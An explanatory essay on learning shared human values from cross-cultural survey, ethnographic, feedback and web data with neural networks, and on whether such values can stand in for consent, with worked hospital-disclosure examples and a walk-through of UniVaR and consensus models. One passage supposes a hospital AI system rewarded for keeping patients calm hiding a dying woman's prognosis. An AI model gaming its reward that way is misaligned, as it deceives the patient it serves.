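# Deriving shared human values from cross-cultural data with deep learning, and whether the result can stand in for consent

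## The proposal, step by step, and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system act in accordance with chosen intentions, values or principles. Somebody has to choose them, and people disagree about ethics, both within and between countries. One proposal is to base the choice largely on data. Social scientists have surveyed people's values in many countries for decades, and people have written much more about what they value. Engineers could train a neural network on this material to find the values that peoples share. On this view, an AI system that acted on those values would be doing what humanity would agree to if asked.

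The proposal is attractive because a widely used AI system affects people who do not share its developers' ethics, and nobody can put every case to eight billion people. In *Who should make the rules that govern AI?*, an interview with the magazine Nautilus, Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind held that everyone the technology affects should have a say in its principles. They also said this would be difficult, because someone would have to gather views from the whole world, and do so repeatedly as those views change. If nobody does, the developers' own values go into the product by default. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) call this value imposition in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*. Compared with that, even a rough estimate drawn from many cultures looks like an improvement.

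The proposal has four steps:

1. Collect data on what people in many cultures hold to be important or right.
2. Train a network to represent those values as numbers, so that it can compare people and groups.
3. Apply a rule that picks out the values they share.
4. Treat the shared values as what people would consent to, and let AI systems act on them.

No single author appears to defend all four. *PLURAL* (2026), a global dataset for alignment, took people's values from survey answers, kept them unchanged, and left the handling of conflicts to others. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) proposed deep learning as the way to capture a broad range of human preferences, but presented the work as only a first step. Fung and colleagues (2024) built UniVaR, a numerical representation of the values in language models' output, not those of populations. *What are human values* (2024) is closest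 to the full proposal. It splits the job into eliciting values from people, reconciling them into a target, and training a model towards that target, to which the proposal adds the claim about consent.

### Terms

A value is what a person or group holds to be important or right, for example that sick people are owed the truth. A preference is narrower and ranks particular options, as when someone would rather hear bad news in the morning. A norm is a rule that a group expects its members to keep, such as telling relatives bad news first. People can obey a norm without sharing the value behind it.

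Alignment research often fails to distinguish these. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. They judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% named no specific group whose values a system should follow. The 79% figure is uncertain. The annotators agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22.

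A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. To train the network, engineers feed in examples, measure how far the output is from the target, change the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Deep learning means training a network with many layers, without hand-written rules. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

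An embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent a text, a person or an answer. Similar items lie close together, so two survey respondents who answer alike would have similar lists. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, such representations sometimes approximate the ones in people's minds, but they are not a full theory of how people think.

Consent comes in three forms. A patient who agrees to an operation after hearing the risks gives actual consent. A patient who holds out an arm for the blood-pressure cuff gives tacit consent, which others infer from conduct. Hypothetical consent is the claim that a person would agree under stated conditions, though nobody has asked them.

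### One case through all four steps

Suppose a hospital runs an AI system that drafts messages about test results and chooses who receives them first. A biopsy shows that a woman has cancer that will kill her within months. Her son has asked the staff not to tell her.

Researchers already put questions of this general sort to language models. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 invented dilemmas, each ending in a yes-or-no question about a proposed action. Pairs of models gave the same answer in 79% of comparisons. The researchers did not define correct answers, so this figure measures only how often the models agreed, and errors they shared would raise it too.

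The data on disclosure are old and new, and they do not line up neatly. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) reported a survey of people aged 65 and over in the United States, 200 from each of four ethnic groups:

| Group | Would tell the patient of metastatic cancer | Would tell the patient of a terminal prognosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korean Americans | 47% | 35% |
| Mexican Americans | 65% | 48% |
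| European Americans | 87% | 69% |
| African Americans | 88% | 63% |

Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues (2026) found in *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* that 90.5% of their 737 participants in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, wanted the patient to be told the diagnosis. Only 36% of patients (a group that seems to include relatives), 25% of the public and 7% of health workers wanted her to be told of a poor prognosis. In China, relatives interviewed for *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (2026) said they looked up the disease and judged the patient's state, then decided within the family whether to tell the patient. They found it harder to hide the diagnosis as the cancer progressed and new treatments needed explaining.

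A contrast between Western candour and Eastern discretion is too crude a summary of these differences. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (2025) cites research according to which Western patients, too, typically decide together with family and friends. In a survey described in *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* (2025), 16.3% of doctors treating children with cancer in Japan deferred disclosure to the family, compared with 6.9% in the United States. Deferring was more common in Japan, but most of the Japanese doctors surveyed did not do it either.

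The network would turn such answers into embeddings, placing people who favour telling the patient in one region of the embedding space and people who favour telling the family in another. It might also estimate how a group would answer a question its members were never asked, which is much of the reason for using a network instead of a table.

The next step is to choose a rule for what counts as shared. If the rule requires a majority in every group, "tell the patient the diagnosis" fails on the 1995 figures, because Korean Americans fall just short. If the rule averages the four groups, the same value passes with 72%. Telling the patient a terminal prognosis also passes on average, at 54%, although two of the four groups are against it. In Jeddah, the diagnosis passes under either rule and the prognosis fails under both. The woman's news is both a diagnosis and a prognosis, so the result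 also depends on which question the system applies to her case. More abstract values, such as compassion for the sick, would probably pass everywhere but would not settle the son's request.

If the rule returns "tell the patient", the system sends her the message, and its operators defend this by claiming that people across these cultures would agree to it. A doctor on the ward could instead seek her actual consent with one question. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* (2026), on a form of brain cancer, advises doctors who meet such requests to ask patients whether they want information directly or would rather have relatives as the main contact. The proposal has a better case when nobody can ask, either because the patient is unconscious or because the hospital must set a default for thousands of people before any of them falls ill.

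### Gabriel's two problems and three routes

Gabriel, a philosopher, argued in 2020 that alignment involves both a technical problem, how to encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative problem, which values to encode and who may decide. He doubted that engineers could solve the technical problem first and then add whatever values they liked. Much of machine learning works by reinforcement, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more. This suits moral theories that tell people to maximise something. It suits rights less well, because a right forbids certain acts however large the gain. For example, a hospital system rewarded for keeping patients calm could get more reward by hiding the woman's prognosis. A right to know would forbid this even if it made patients calmer on average.

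Gabriel also denied that inference from human data could settle the normative problem by itself, because someone still has to decide whose behaviour goes into the data, and people can be mistaken about what is right. This objection applies directly to the first two steps of the proposal if they stand alone. He proposed looking for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory, and described three ways to find them.

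One is the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principle, each for their own reasons. Gabriel's main candidate for such a consensus was human rights. He also considered published codes of AI ethics. A review of 84 documents had found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but wide disagreement about what the principles meant and to whom they applied.

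Another, also from Rawls, is agreement on the principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thought they would probably insist on safety, and perhaps on limits to the gap between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

The last idea is social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision, whether by calculation or by voting and debate. Its paradoxes are relevant to any rule for picking out shared values.

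The proposal borrows from overlapping consensus, social choice and the veil of ignorance, but omits part of each. Its search for common ground resembles an overlapping consensus, but Rawls's parties endorse a principle for a stated purpose and continue to endorse it once they live under it, whereas a network detects only that answers coincide. The selection rule is a form of social choice in which nobody votes. The claim that people *would* agree has the form of the veil of ignorance, but the veil hides people's actual beliefs from them, while the network uses those beliefs as its input. A defender can reply that the data merely stand in for a deliberation that nobody can hold, but would then need to argue that the deliberation would lead to the same result as the data.

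Gabriel's later work moves further towards procedure. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with whatever principles come out of fair processes, because the operation of an AI system needs to be justified to the people it affects.

### Human rights as a rival source

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, already offers a list of principles with support across cultures, and it was produced without a neural network. The drafting committee included representatives of China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India alongside the Western powers, and two covenants of 1966 drew on a larger group of states after decolonisation. Prabhakaran and colleagues, Gabriel among them, propose these rights as a basis for aligning AI. They cite support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian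 thought, and the use of rights in indigenous movements and the Arab Spring.

They answer four objections. The first is that rights miss collective goods and the distribution of wealth, to which they reply that rights cover only a set of especially important claims. They answer cultural relativists with the political scientist Jack Donnelly's notion of "relative universality", which holds that rights are a minimal response to basic human values that many cultures recognise, and to the threats that modern institutions pose to human dignity. They grant that Western states have used rights talk for their own ends, but point out that anti-colonial movements used it as well. The last objection is that human rights ignore other forms of life, to which they reply that other things matter too.

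The first and last of these replies are concessions about scope, and they have a drawback. Gabriel had noted that negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wide support but decide few cases, while positive rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. Rights still have an advantage over values extracted by a network, because they are set out in a public text that anyone can read, cite and dispute article by article. But the parties to the treaties were states, so the treaties also fall short of each person's own agreement.

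Under the guidance on glioblastoma, every patient has a right to information about their condition, which includes the power to delegate disclosure or decisions to someone else. The woman therefore chooses how her diagnosis is handled, whereas a tally would make the answer depend on the share of people in her culture who would tell her.

### From "people hold this" to "this is right"

Suppose the network correctly estimates that nine in ten people in every culture think doctors should tell dying patients the truth. That is a descriptive claim about what people believe. It does not follow that doctors should tell dying patients the truth, which is a normative claim about what anyone ought to do. Large majorities have accepted practices that later generations judged to be grave injustices. In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained that moralists moved from "is" to "ought" without explaining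 the step. A larger dataset makes the descriptive claim more accurate but does not supply the missing explanation.

One might want two things from an answer to a moral question: a reason to think it correct, and the standing to act on it among people who disagree. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, find that three current methods provide neither on questions where people reasonably disagree: crowdsourcing moral judgements, training on human ratings, and training against a written list of principles. The proposal can give up on showing that its answer is correct, and it seeks the standing to act on that answer through consent.

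Consent seems well suited to linking data about people to permission for AI systems. Whether people consent is a fact about them, so data could in principle provide evidence of it, and their consent changes what others may do. For example, a surgeon's incision would be an assault if the patient had not agreed to it. If people had agreed to let AI systems act on a certain value, the systems could have permission to do so even if the value was open to doubt.

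The network only predicts agreement, however, and philosophers dispute whether predicted agreement carries any of the force of actual agreement. People can also hold a value without agreeing that a machine may act on it. Most of the participants in Jeddah wanted the patient to know her diagnosis, and 89% wanted the news given face to face, most often by the head of the medical team. Participants who answered this way endorsed telling the patient, but they did not agree to let a computer do it.

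## Where data on values across cultures come from

Researchers can't observe values directly, so they infer them from evidence such as answers to a questionnaire, choices between two chatbot replies or an anthropologist's field notes. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ask whose values any such evidence represents, in which situations people expressed them, and what the researchers treat as the sign of a value.

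Yao and colleagues sort the existing data for cultural alignment into four kinds. Surveys sample real populations, but their questions are mostly about general propositions. Interaction and feedback data record how people react to particular AI replies, though people may like a reply for its style. Synthetic data are answers that an LLM writes in the role of, say, a Japanese grandmother, and they reflect how the model portrays her. The fourth kind, "Overton-pluralistic" data, gathers several defensible views on a question, usually with little evidence of which communities hold them. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. The list leaves out ethnographic archives and the ordinary web text on which developers train language models, both of which matter to the proposal.

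### Survey answers

The World Values Survey (WVS) is a questionnaire on values that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his team started in 1981. It has since run in more than 120 societies, with a new wave about every five years. For the seventh wave, national teams drew random samples of adults living in private households and interviewed most of them face to face. The WVS asked for an effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries, 1,000 in those with fewer than two million inhabitants, and at least 1,500 in very large and diverse ones. An effective sample of 1,200 is as precise as a simple random sample of 1,200, and teams that interview clusters of neighbours need more people to reach it. Together with a sister survey in Europe, the wave covers more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Sample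 sizes barely grow with population, so anyone who pools the samples must decide how much weight to give each country.

One item in the World Values Survey is the statement "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents." The interviewer reads it aloud and records a number from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly), or −1 if the respondent does not know and −2 if the respondent refuses to answer. A network trained on the data receives a single number for this question, alongside other numbers for the person's country, age, sex and so on. The number does not show why the person chose that answer or what they think the duty includes. A son who agrees strongly might think it requires him to keep his mother's prognosis from her, or to make sure she hears it.

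Numerical survey answers also need checking before use. DataFirst's *Justifiable*, a catalogue page for the pooled South African files from 1982 to 2013, shows how the survey stores answers on whether euthanasia is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Of 16,786 records, 6,275 hold a 1 and 961 hold a 10. Another 846 hold −1 or −2, which mark people who gave no opinion, yet the catalogue counts every record as valid. An engineer who averaged the whole column would get about 3.5, but the average among people who gave an opinion is about 3.8. Avoiding this error requires reading the codebook.

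A bigger limitation is that the survey records stated ideals. Yao and colleagues tested how well such ideals predict judgments on cases. Participants filled in a standard 21-item questionnaire on ten basic values, and later ranked the values that mattered to them in specific situations. Their questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a situation about 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An LLM translated the values people named into the questionnaire's ten categories, and any mistakes it made would probably have lowered that figure. Even so, such weak prediction is a problem for a system that must decide what to do in a hospital from general value profiles.

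Respondents do consent, but only to contribute to research on what people believe. Interviewers tell them that taking part is voluntary and anonymous, and that the survey is a non-commercial academic project. The catalogue record for the seventh wave also rules out commercial use of the data.

### When equal scores do not mean equal values

A survey has measurement equivalence if its questions measure the same thing in the same way in every group. Without it, comparing two countries' average scores can suggest a difference in values where there is none, or hide a real one.

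Translation is the obvious difficulty in comparing answers across countries. WVS teams must translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks, and each translation goes through several checks before fieldwork. Interviewers must read every question exactly as written. But one item asks how much confidence people have in "churches", which national teams replace with "mosques", "temples" or whatever fits. This makes the question intelligible, though confidence in a national church with a single leadership may differ in kind from confidence in independent temples.

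Even with a perfect translation, two respondents could agree equally strongly with the item on parents and have different duties in mind. The item may bring to mind visits and phone calls where the state runs good nursing homes, but where there are none, it is about whether old people should have any care at all.

People also use answer scales differently. Some tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, which is called acquiescence. Others favour the ends of a scale or stay near its middle. These response styles vary between countries as well as between individuals. Acquiescence would push answers to the item on parents towards 1, making people's sense of duty look stronger than it is. The interview method can add to this, since people often give more respectable answers to a person than to a screen. In the seventh wave, respondents in Canada and the Netherlands filled in the questionnaire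 online, while most other countries used interviewers.

The usual test for equivalence needs several items that are meant to measure one value. It models each answer as

answer = τ + λ × value + error

where "value" is the strength of the underlying value, which nobody observes, λ is how far the answer moves when that strength rises by one unit, and τ is the answer expected when the strength is zero. Researchers fit this model to all countries at once and tighten it in stages. First they check that the same items belong together everywhere (configural equivalence). Then they require λ to be the same in every country (metric equivalence), and finally τ as well (scalar equivalence). If a requirement makes the model fit the data much worse, the scale fails at that stage.

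If a scale passes the metric stage, researchers can compare relationships across countries, for example whether religious people value tradition more in both Spain and Poland. They can compare averages only if the scale also passes the scalar stage. If τ is half a point higher in one country, that country's average answer will be half a point higher even when the two populations hold the value equally strongly.

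Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz ran this test in *Bringing Values Back In* (2008), on the 21 value items of the European Social Survey in 20 countries. Schwartz's theory distinguishes ten basic values, but they could separate only seven in the data. The scale passed the metric stage but failed the scalar one across all 20 countries, so researchers could compare averages only within some smaller groups of countries. A worldwide comparison would have more difficulty passing, because these countries were nearly all European and the survey is one of the most carefully run.

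Christian Welzel and Inglehart, who built well-known indices from WVS data, have argued that critics put too much weight on such tests. In their view, an index is valid if its national averages relate as expected to other facts about countries, such as how democratic their institutions are. This is a reasonable defence of using an index to study how societies develop, but it helps the proposal less, because a national average can correlate with democracy even if people in two countries mean different things by their answers. A network doesn't solve this problem by itself, because if it trains on raw scores, it will learn differences in τ as though they were differences in values.

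### Ethnographic archives

Anthropologists have described many societies that no survey has reached. The largest organised collection of their work is the Human Relations Area Files (HRAF), which a consortium of universities founded at Yale in 1949. It holds hundreds of thousands of pages on more than 300 cultures, from books, articles and field reports by ethnographers, missionaries and travellers. HRAF's staff index each paragraph using a list of more than 700 subjects, so a researcher can find every passage on the care of the sick in 60 societies, for example. In some of the best-known studies of moral universals, coders then read the passages and record whether each one shows approval or disapproval of a given act.

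The archive is useful because it covers how people behave. An ethnographer may describe details that a questionnaire doesn't record, such as who sat with a dying woman, what they told her, and how the neighbours treated a son who stayed away.

Ethnographic descriptions are written by outsiders, are often decades old, and rely on a few informants, who may have been the men or elders most willing to talk. A description usually presents one custom for the whole society, so it cannot show what share of people approved of the custom or privately resented it. A rule missing from the description may still have existed, because the ethnographer may have thought it too ordinary to mention. Neighbouring societies also borrow from each other. If ten of them share a rule because it spread from one place, they are much weaker evidence for a universal value than ten independent cases. Anthropologists call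 this Galton's problem and try to reduce it by sampling societies that are far apart. Training a network on the whole archive would bring the problem back.

### Human ratings of AI answers

AI companies collect their own data on people's judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies from a language model and choose the better one, and developers then train the model to give replies like the chosen ones. A dataset that the AI company Anthropic released for this purpose contains about 169,000 such pairs. Unlike a survey, it records reactions to concrete requests, so researchers have to infer the raters' values from their choices.

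Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, tried to do so. They searched nine journals in philosophy, ethics and the study of technology for articles on "human value", gave each article a value according to its main theme, and grouped the results into seven broad categories. Five annotators, whose nationalities included Indian, American, Nigerian and Pakistani, then labelled 6,501 texts from Anthropic's dataset. On 200 texts that all five labelled separately, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The labels came out as follows:

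| Value | Texts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information seeking (for immediate use) | 2,403 | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge (for understanding) | 1,999 | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.1% |

About two thirds of the texts thus concern information, and very few concern justice or rights. Obi and colleagues next trained a language model on these labels and ran it over the whole Anthropic dataset and two others. When they checked 500 of its labels by hand, 84% were right. Justice and rights came last everywhere, with 1.8% of the Anthropic texts, 0.2% of Alpaca GPT-4 and 0.04% of OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons. (Alpaca GPT-4 is an odd case of human feedback, since the model GPT-4 wrote its answers.)

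These figures probably don't measure anyone's values. The labels describe what an exchange was about. For example, an exchange in which a user asked which branch of the military has the most personnel, and got a factual reply, counts under wisdom and knowledge. The researchers also ran their classifier separately on the replies that raters chose and the ones they rejected, and the results were almost identical. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.8% of the chosen texts and 33.7% of the rejected ones, and justice for 1.8% of both. If the labels captured what the raters cared about, the results would probably differ. The results may be similar partly because the classifier read only the first 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text, and the two texts in a pair are the same until the final reply. The audit does show that this material contains few exchanges about justice or rights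 for a model to learn from.

Yao and colleagues examined the raters' motives more directly. They used PRISM, a set of about 8,000 conversations between language models and people from many countries, and kept those in which users had set out to discuss values or controversial subjects. An LLM sorted the reasons that users gave for preferring a reply:

| Reason given | Share of feedback |
| --- | --- |
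| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
| Agreement with their values | 11.4% |

Users could give more than one reason. Values can also influence a choice without being mentioned, so 11.4% may be too low. But mentions of values did not rise steadily as the values expressed in the replies differed more. Values came up in 10.4% of the feedback on the quarter of pairs that differed most, compared with 15.5% in the second-lowest quarter. A network that treats every preference as evidence of a user's values would therefore learn a good deal about preferences for clear writing and accurate facts.

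### Web text

Web text is by far the largest source. Automated programs follow links and copy the pages they find, and developers remove duplicates, spam and other unwanted material. The result can run to trillions of words in well over a hundred languages, though English has the largest share. Researchers also make smaller collections for narrower purposes. CultureBank, one of the datasets from which Yao and colleagues drew questions, has 22,990 descriptions of cultural practices taken from social media.

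Web text about whether to tell patients they are dying might include a hospital leaflet, a sermon, a scene from a television drama and a post by a daughter who still regrets staying silent. Such text is richer than a rating from 1 to 5 because people give reasons, describe what they did and argue with one another. But a page often does not give its author's country or age, or show whether the author was sincere. People also write more about what is unusual or disputed than about what everyone around them assumes, and many people write nothing in public. An opinion that appears on thousands of pages may come from a few prolific authors or from a language model, since these models now generate part of the web. How often a value appears in web text is therefore weak evidence of how many people hold it.

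### Answers that language models write

Collecting data from people is expensive. For their own dataset, Yao and colleagues paid recruitment firms about $15 to $28.50 per hour of a participant's time, including fees. Many researchers have instead used LLMs, which can produce thousands of answers in the role of any nationality for much less. Yao and colleagues also count *PLURAL*, the dataset built from survey answers, as LLM-generated because a model writes its text from people's values.

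The method usually starts with a persona. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, told models to imagine being a person of a given country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and to answer World Values Survey (WVS) questions as that person would. They compared the models' answers with those of real respondents from 14 countries on 31 items. They also trained each model further on real WVS answers, a common way to make a model reflect a culture more faithfully.

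The extra training moved all six models closer to the human answers on average, but it also made their answers far more uniform. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity as the average difference between answers given in the roles of people from different countries, with identical answers scoring 0. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before the training and below 11 after it. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of real respondents said "somewhat", while nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" for every persona.

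Some of this uniformity arises because each model always gave its most probable answer. The untrained models did the same but varied much more. All six models were small, with nine billion weights or fewer, so the figures may not hold for the largest systems.

Synthetic answers leave out much of the disagreement among real people, so anyone who searched them for shared values would find plenty. Yao and colleagues, who tested other models against people in four Asian countries, also found less variety in the simulated answers than in the participants' own. The simulated answers were closer to what people believed their community expected than to what they personally endorsed. They matched adults under 45 better than older adults, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

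### Asking people about particular situations

Yao and colleagues built the Re³Culture dataset to try to answer all three of their questions with human data. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore took part. Each chose situations from a prepared list, ranked the values relevant to each situation, wrote a reply guided by that ranking, and listed replies that would be inappropriate. They did this once for their own views and once for what they thought their community expected, a distinction that most datasets do not make. The dataset covers more than 6,000 questions about particular situations. The Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare, gathered far more judgments, but on only one kind of case.

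The rankings changed with the subject. Averaged over the four countries, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions of law and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but much less on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). A single list of a culture's priorities would not show this. Demographic groups within a country also differed nearly as much as the countries did (0.306 against 0.354 on the researchers' measure of distance).

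People can also reach the same answer from different values. One participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared most about accuracy, and the Chinese participant about public safety and social order. In Rawls's terms, this might be a small overlapping consensus. Whether it counts as a shared value depends on whether the network compares their answers or their reasons. Most of the datasets described above do not record reasons.

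Participants in Re³Culture could work on a question only if they rated it at least 4 for cultural distinctiveness, meaning that people in their culture would judge it differently from people elsewhere. This suits a project that adapts AI systems to particular cultures, but it is awkward for the proposal because it filters out the questions on which cultures agree. The dataset will therefore understate how much cultures have in common. To estimate what is shared, researchers would have to ask people with the same care about situations chosen without that filter.

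## How neural networks learn values from such data

What a neural network learns about values depends on its training task as much as on the data. Older software counts words from a prepared dictionary, such as "duty" or "unfair", whereas a network learns which features of a text help with the task. Researchers have used at least three tasks to learn about values: identifying the source of an answer, estimating the consensus behind many people's answers, and predicting how people would judge a situation.

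### Identifying the source of an answer

Pascale Fung's group in Hong Kong built UniVaR, a representation that learns by identifying sources. Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* that the usual theories of values are too coarse to describe a language model. Geert Hofstede's theory of national cultures, for example, has six dimensions, and Schwartz's refined theory has 19. They wanted an embedding with many more dimensions.

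The researchers began with 87 core values from five bodies of research, including the World Values Survey and Schwartz's work. An LLM wrote 50 questions about each value, such as whether you would rather work overtime to finish a project or delegate tasks to protect your work-life balance. After the researchers removed irrelevant questions, 4,296 remained, and four paraphrases of each brought the total to 21,480. A translation program put the questions into 25 languages, and LLMs answered them. The program then translated everything back into English so that the network could not recognise a Chinese answer by its characters. This produced about a million question-and-answer pairs for training.

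Each answer is labelled only with its source, a particular model working in a particular language, and not with the values it expresses. GPT-4 in English and GPT-4 in Chinese count as two sources because earlier research had found that models express different values in different languages. The study used 15 LLMs, eight for training and seven to test the result on unfamiliar models, giving 127 sources in all. Cahyawijaya and colleagues assume that all the answers from one source express the same set of values.

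UniVaR is a Siamese network, which applies one encoder, with the same weights, to two inputs. Here each input is a set of questions and answers, and both sets come from the same source. The encoder turns each set into an embedding. Training then pulls the two embeddings together and pushes them away from the embeddings of other sources, which is why the method is known as contrastive learning. The quantity that training reduces is the InfoNCE loss:

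L = −(1/B) × Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(xᵢ, yᵢ)/t) / Σⱼ exp(sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)/t) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- B is the number of pairs that the network processes together, known as a batch.
- xᵢ and yᵢ are the two embeddings of pair i, which come from the same source.
- yⱼ is the second embedding of any pair in the batch, including pair i itself.
- sim measures how similar two embeddings are.
- t is the temperature, a positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the result.
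- exp is the exponential function and log the natural logarithm. Both sums run over the whole batch.

The fraction is the correct partner's share of the total similarity. Suppose a batch has three pairs, and the first embedding has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two. At a temperature of 1, the fraction is about 0.49 and the loss for this pair is 0.72. If all three similarities were equal, the fraction would be one third and the loss 1.10. At a temperature of 0.1, the original similarities give a fraction above 0.99 and a loss close to zero. To reduce the loss, the encoder has to find what two sets of answers from one source share and other sources lack. The researchers hope this is mostly values, since they paraphrased the questions and translated everything into English to remove other clues.

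UniVaR was tested on new answers by measuring how often the source of each answer, out of 127, could be identified from its embedding. The test questions came from four collections not used for training. However, two of these, the World Values Survey and a questionnaire by Schwartz, had already supplied some of the 87 values, so the test was not fully separate from the training.

They identified sources in two ways. The nearest-neighbour method looks up the most similar embeddings whose source is known. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the finished embeddings. The comparison was with ordinary text embeddings, which represent what a text is about:

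| Embedding | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe, first guess | Linear probe, source among top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 0.8% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| Nomic Embed (UniVaR before its training) | 1.0% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| LaBSE (the best ordinary embedding) | 4.0% | 11.8% | 47.5% |
| UniVaR | 20.4% | 18.7% | 61.7% |

An accuracy of 20.4% is about 26 times chance, but about four in five identifications were still wrong. UniVaR's lead over LaBSE shrinks from 16 points to seven with the linear probe. Ordinary embeddings evidently contain much of the same information, but the distances between them don't reflect it.

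The network could also be recognising each model's writing style. To check this, Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran the test on questions that have little to do with values, such as a request to write an algorithm in Python. Accuracy fell from 20.4% to about 2.6%. This is good evidence that UniVaR isn't recognising a general writing style, but it could still be picking up habits that appear only in answers about values, such as how often a model declines to take sides.

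When the researchers plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, answers in the same language tended to cluster, even when different models had written them. Chinese, Japanese and Korean were near one another, as were German, French and Spanish, and Arabic, Indonesian and Malay. English was some distance from the other European languages. This layout resembles a well-known map Inglehart and Welzel drew from survey data.

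UniVaR maps the values of language models, not those of peoples, because models answered all the questions. The researchers use language as a stand-in for culture, but they note that prompting a model in a culture's main language does not guarantee an accurate picture of that culture, and that current models lean towards English-speaking cultures. Arabic and Spanish are also each spoken in many countries, so neither corresponds to a single culture. Two of the models, Aya and JAIS, had learned from a large amount of translated text and expressed similar values whichever language they used, as one would expect if the embeddings reflect how developers trained a model.

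*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to separate the task in a text from two kinds of cultural information: explicit concepts, such as idioms and honorifics, and latent signals, such as tone and indirectness. For each kind, a contrastive loss matches a text with one of similar meaning from the same culture and contrasts it with texts from other cultures. Further layers combine the results into a representation of a cultural identity. CALM then writes an answer, estimates the identity that answer expresses, and tries again if it differs too much from the represented identity.

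On UniVaR's data, CALM identified the source 23.9% of the time by nearest neighbours and 23.0% with a linear probe. This is a modest gain for a system with 32.9 billion weights, about 240 times as many as UniVaR. LLMs also wrote the texts, so the higher score doesn't mean that CALM represents the values of populations any better.

CALM's performance depended considerably on its size in Shen and colleagues' tests, although they attribute it to the design instead. They tested CALM on CultureAtlas, a collection of true and false statements about customs around the world, using three models from the same family. Its F1 score, which combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found, was 76.8% with eight billion weights, 81.2% with 14 billion and 89.1% with 32 billion. Removing the contrastive step from the largest version lowered the score by only 2.2 points.

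CALM's purpose also differs from the search for shared values. Shen and colleagues want an assistant to adapt to its user, for example by not recommending beef to someone in Varanasi, a Hindu holy city. This requires information about how cultures differ.

### Estimating a consensus

A. Kimball Romney and his colleagues developed cultural consensus theory in the 1980s for a problem that anthropologists often face in fieldwork. For example, an anthropologist might ask villagers which plants cure a fever and get different answers. She doesn't know the accepted answers, or which villagers know most about plants. The theory sets out conditions under which she can estimate both from the villagers' answers alone.

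The reasoning is that people who know the accepted answers tend to agree with one another, while people who guess are wrong in different ways. Someone whose answers match other people's across many questions is therefore probably well informed. The model gives that person's answers more weight, which improves its estimate of the accepted answers and, in turn, of who is well informed.

The version for answers on a continuous scale has two equations:

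answer = a × (consensus + error) + b

typical size of the error = difficulty of the question / competence of the respondent

"Consensus" is the group's shared position on the question, which nobody observes directly. Each respondent has a private impression of it, and the impression is less accurate if the question is hard or the respondent's competence is low. The other two terms describe how the person uses the scale. A large a means that someone favours the ends of the scale, and a positive b means that their answers all lean towards the high end. (The model works with answers on a log-odds scale, which stretches the range from 0 to 1 so that it has no upper or lower limit.)

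The terms a and b adjust for each respondent's response style, which would otherwise make survey answers hard to compare. They can't remove a lean that all respondents share, because b is defined to average zero across respondents. The model treats such a lean as part of the consensus.

"Competence" is a reasonable term for knowledge of medicinal plants, but it is more troubling when applied to values. In a town where almost everyone thinks a prognosis should go to the family, a woman who thinks it should go to the patient would receive a low competence score, so her answers would count for less in the estimate of what the town believes. Yet she may know what her neighbours think and disagree with them.

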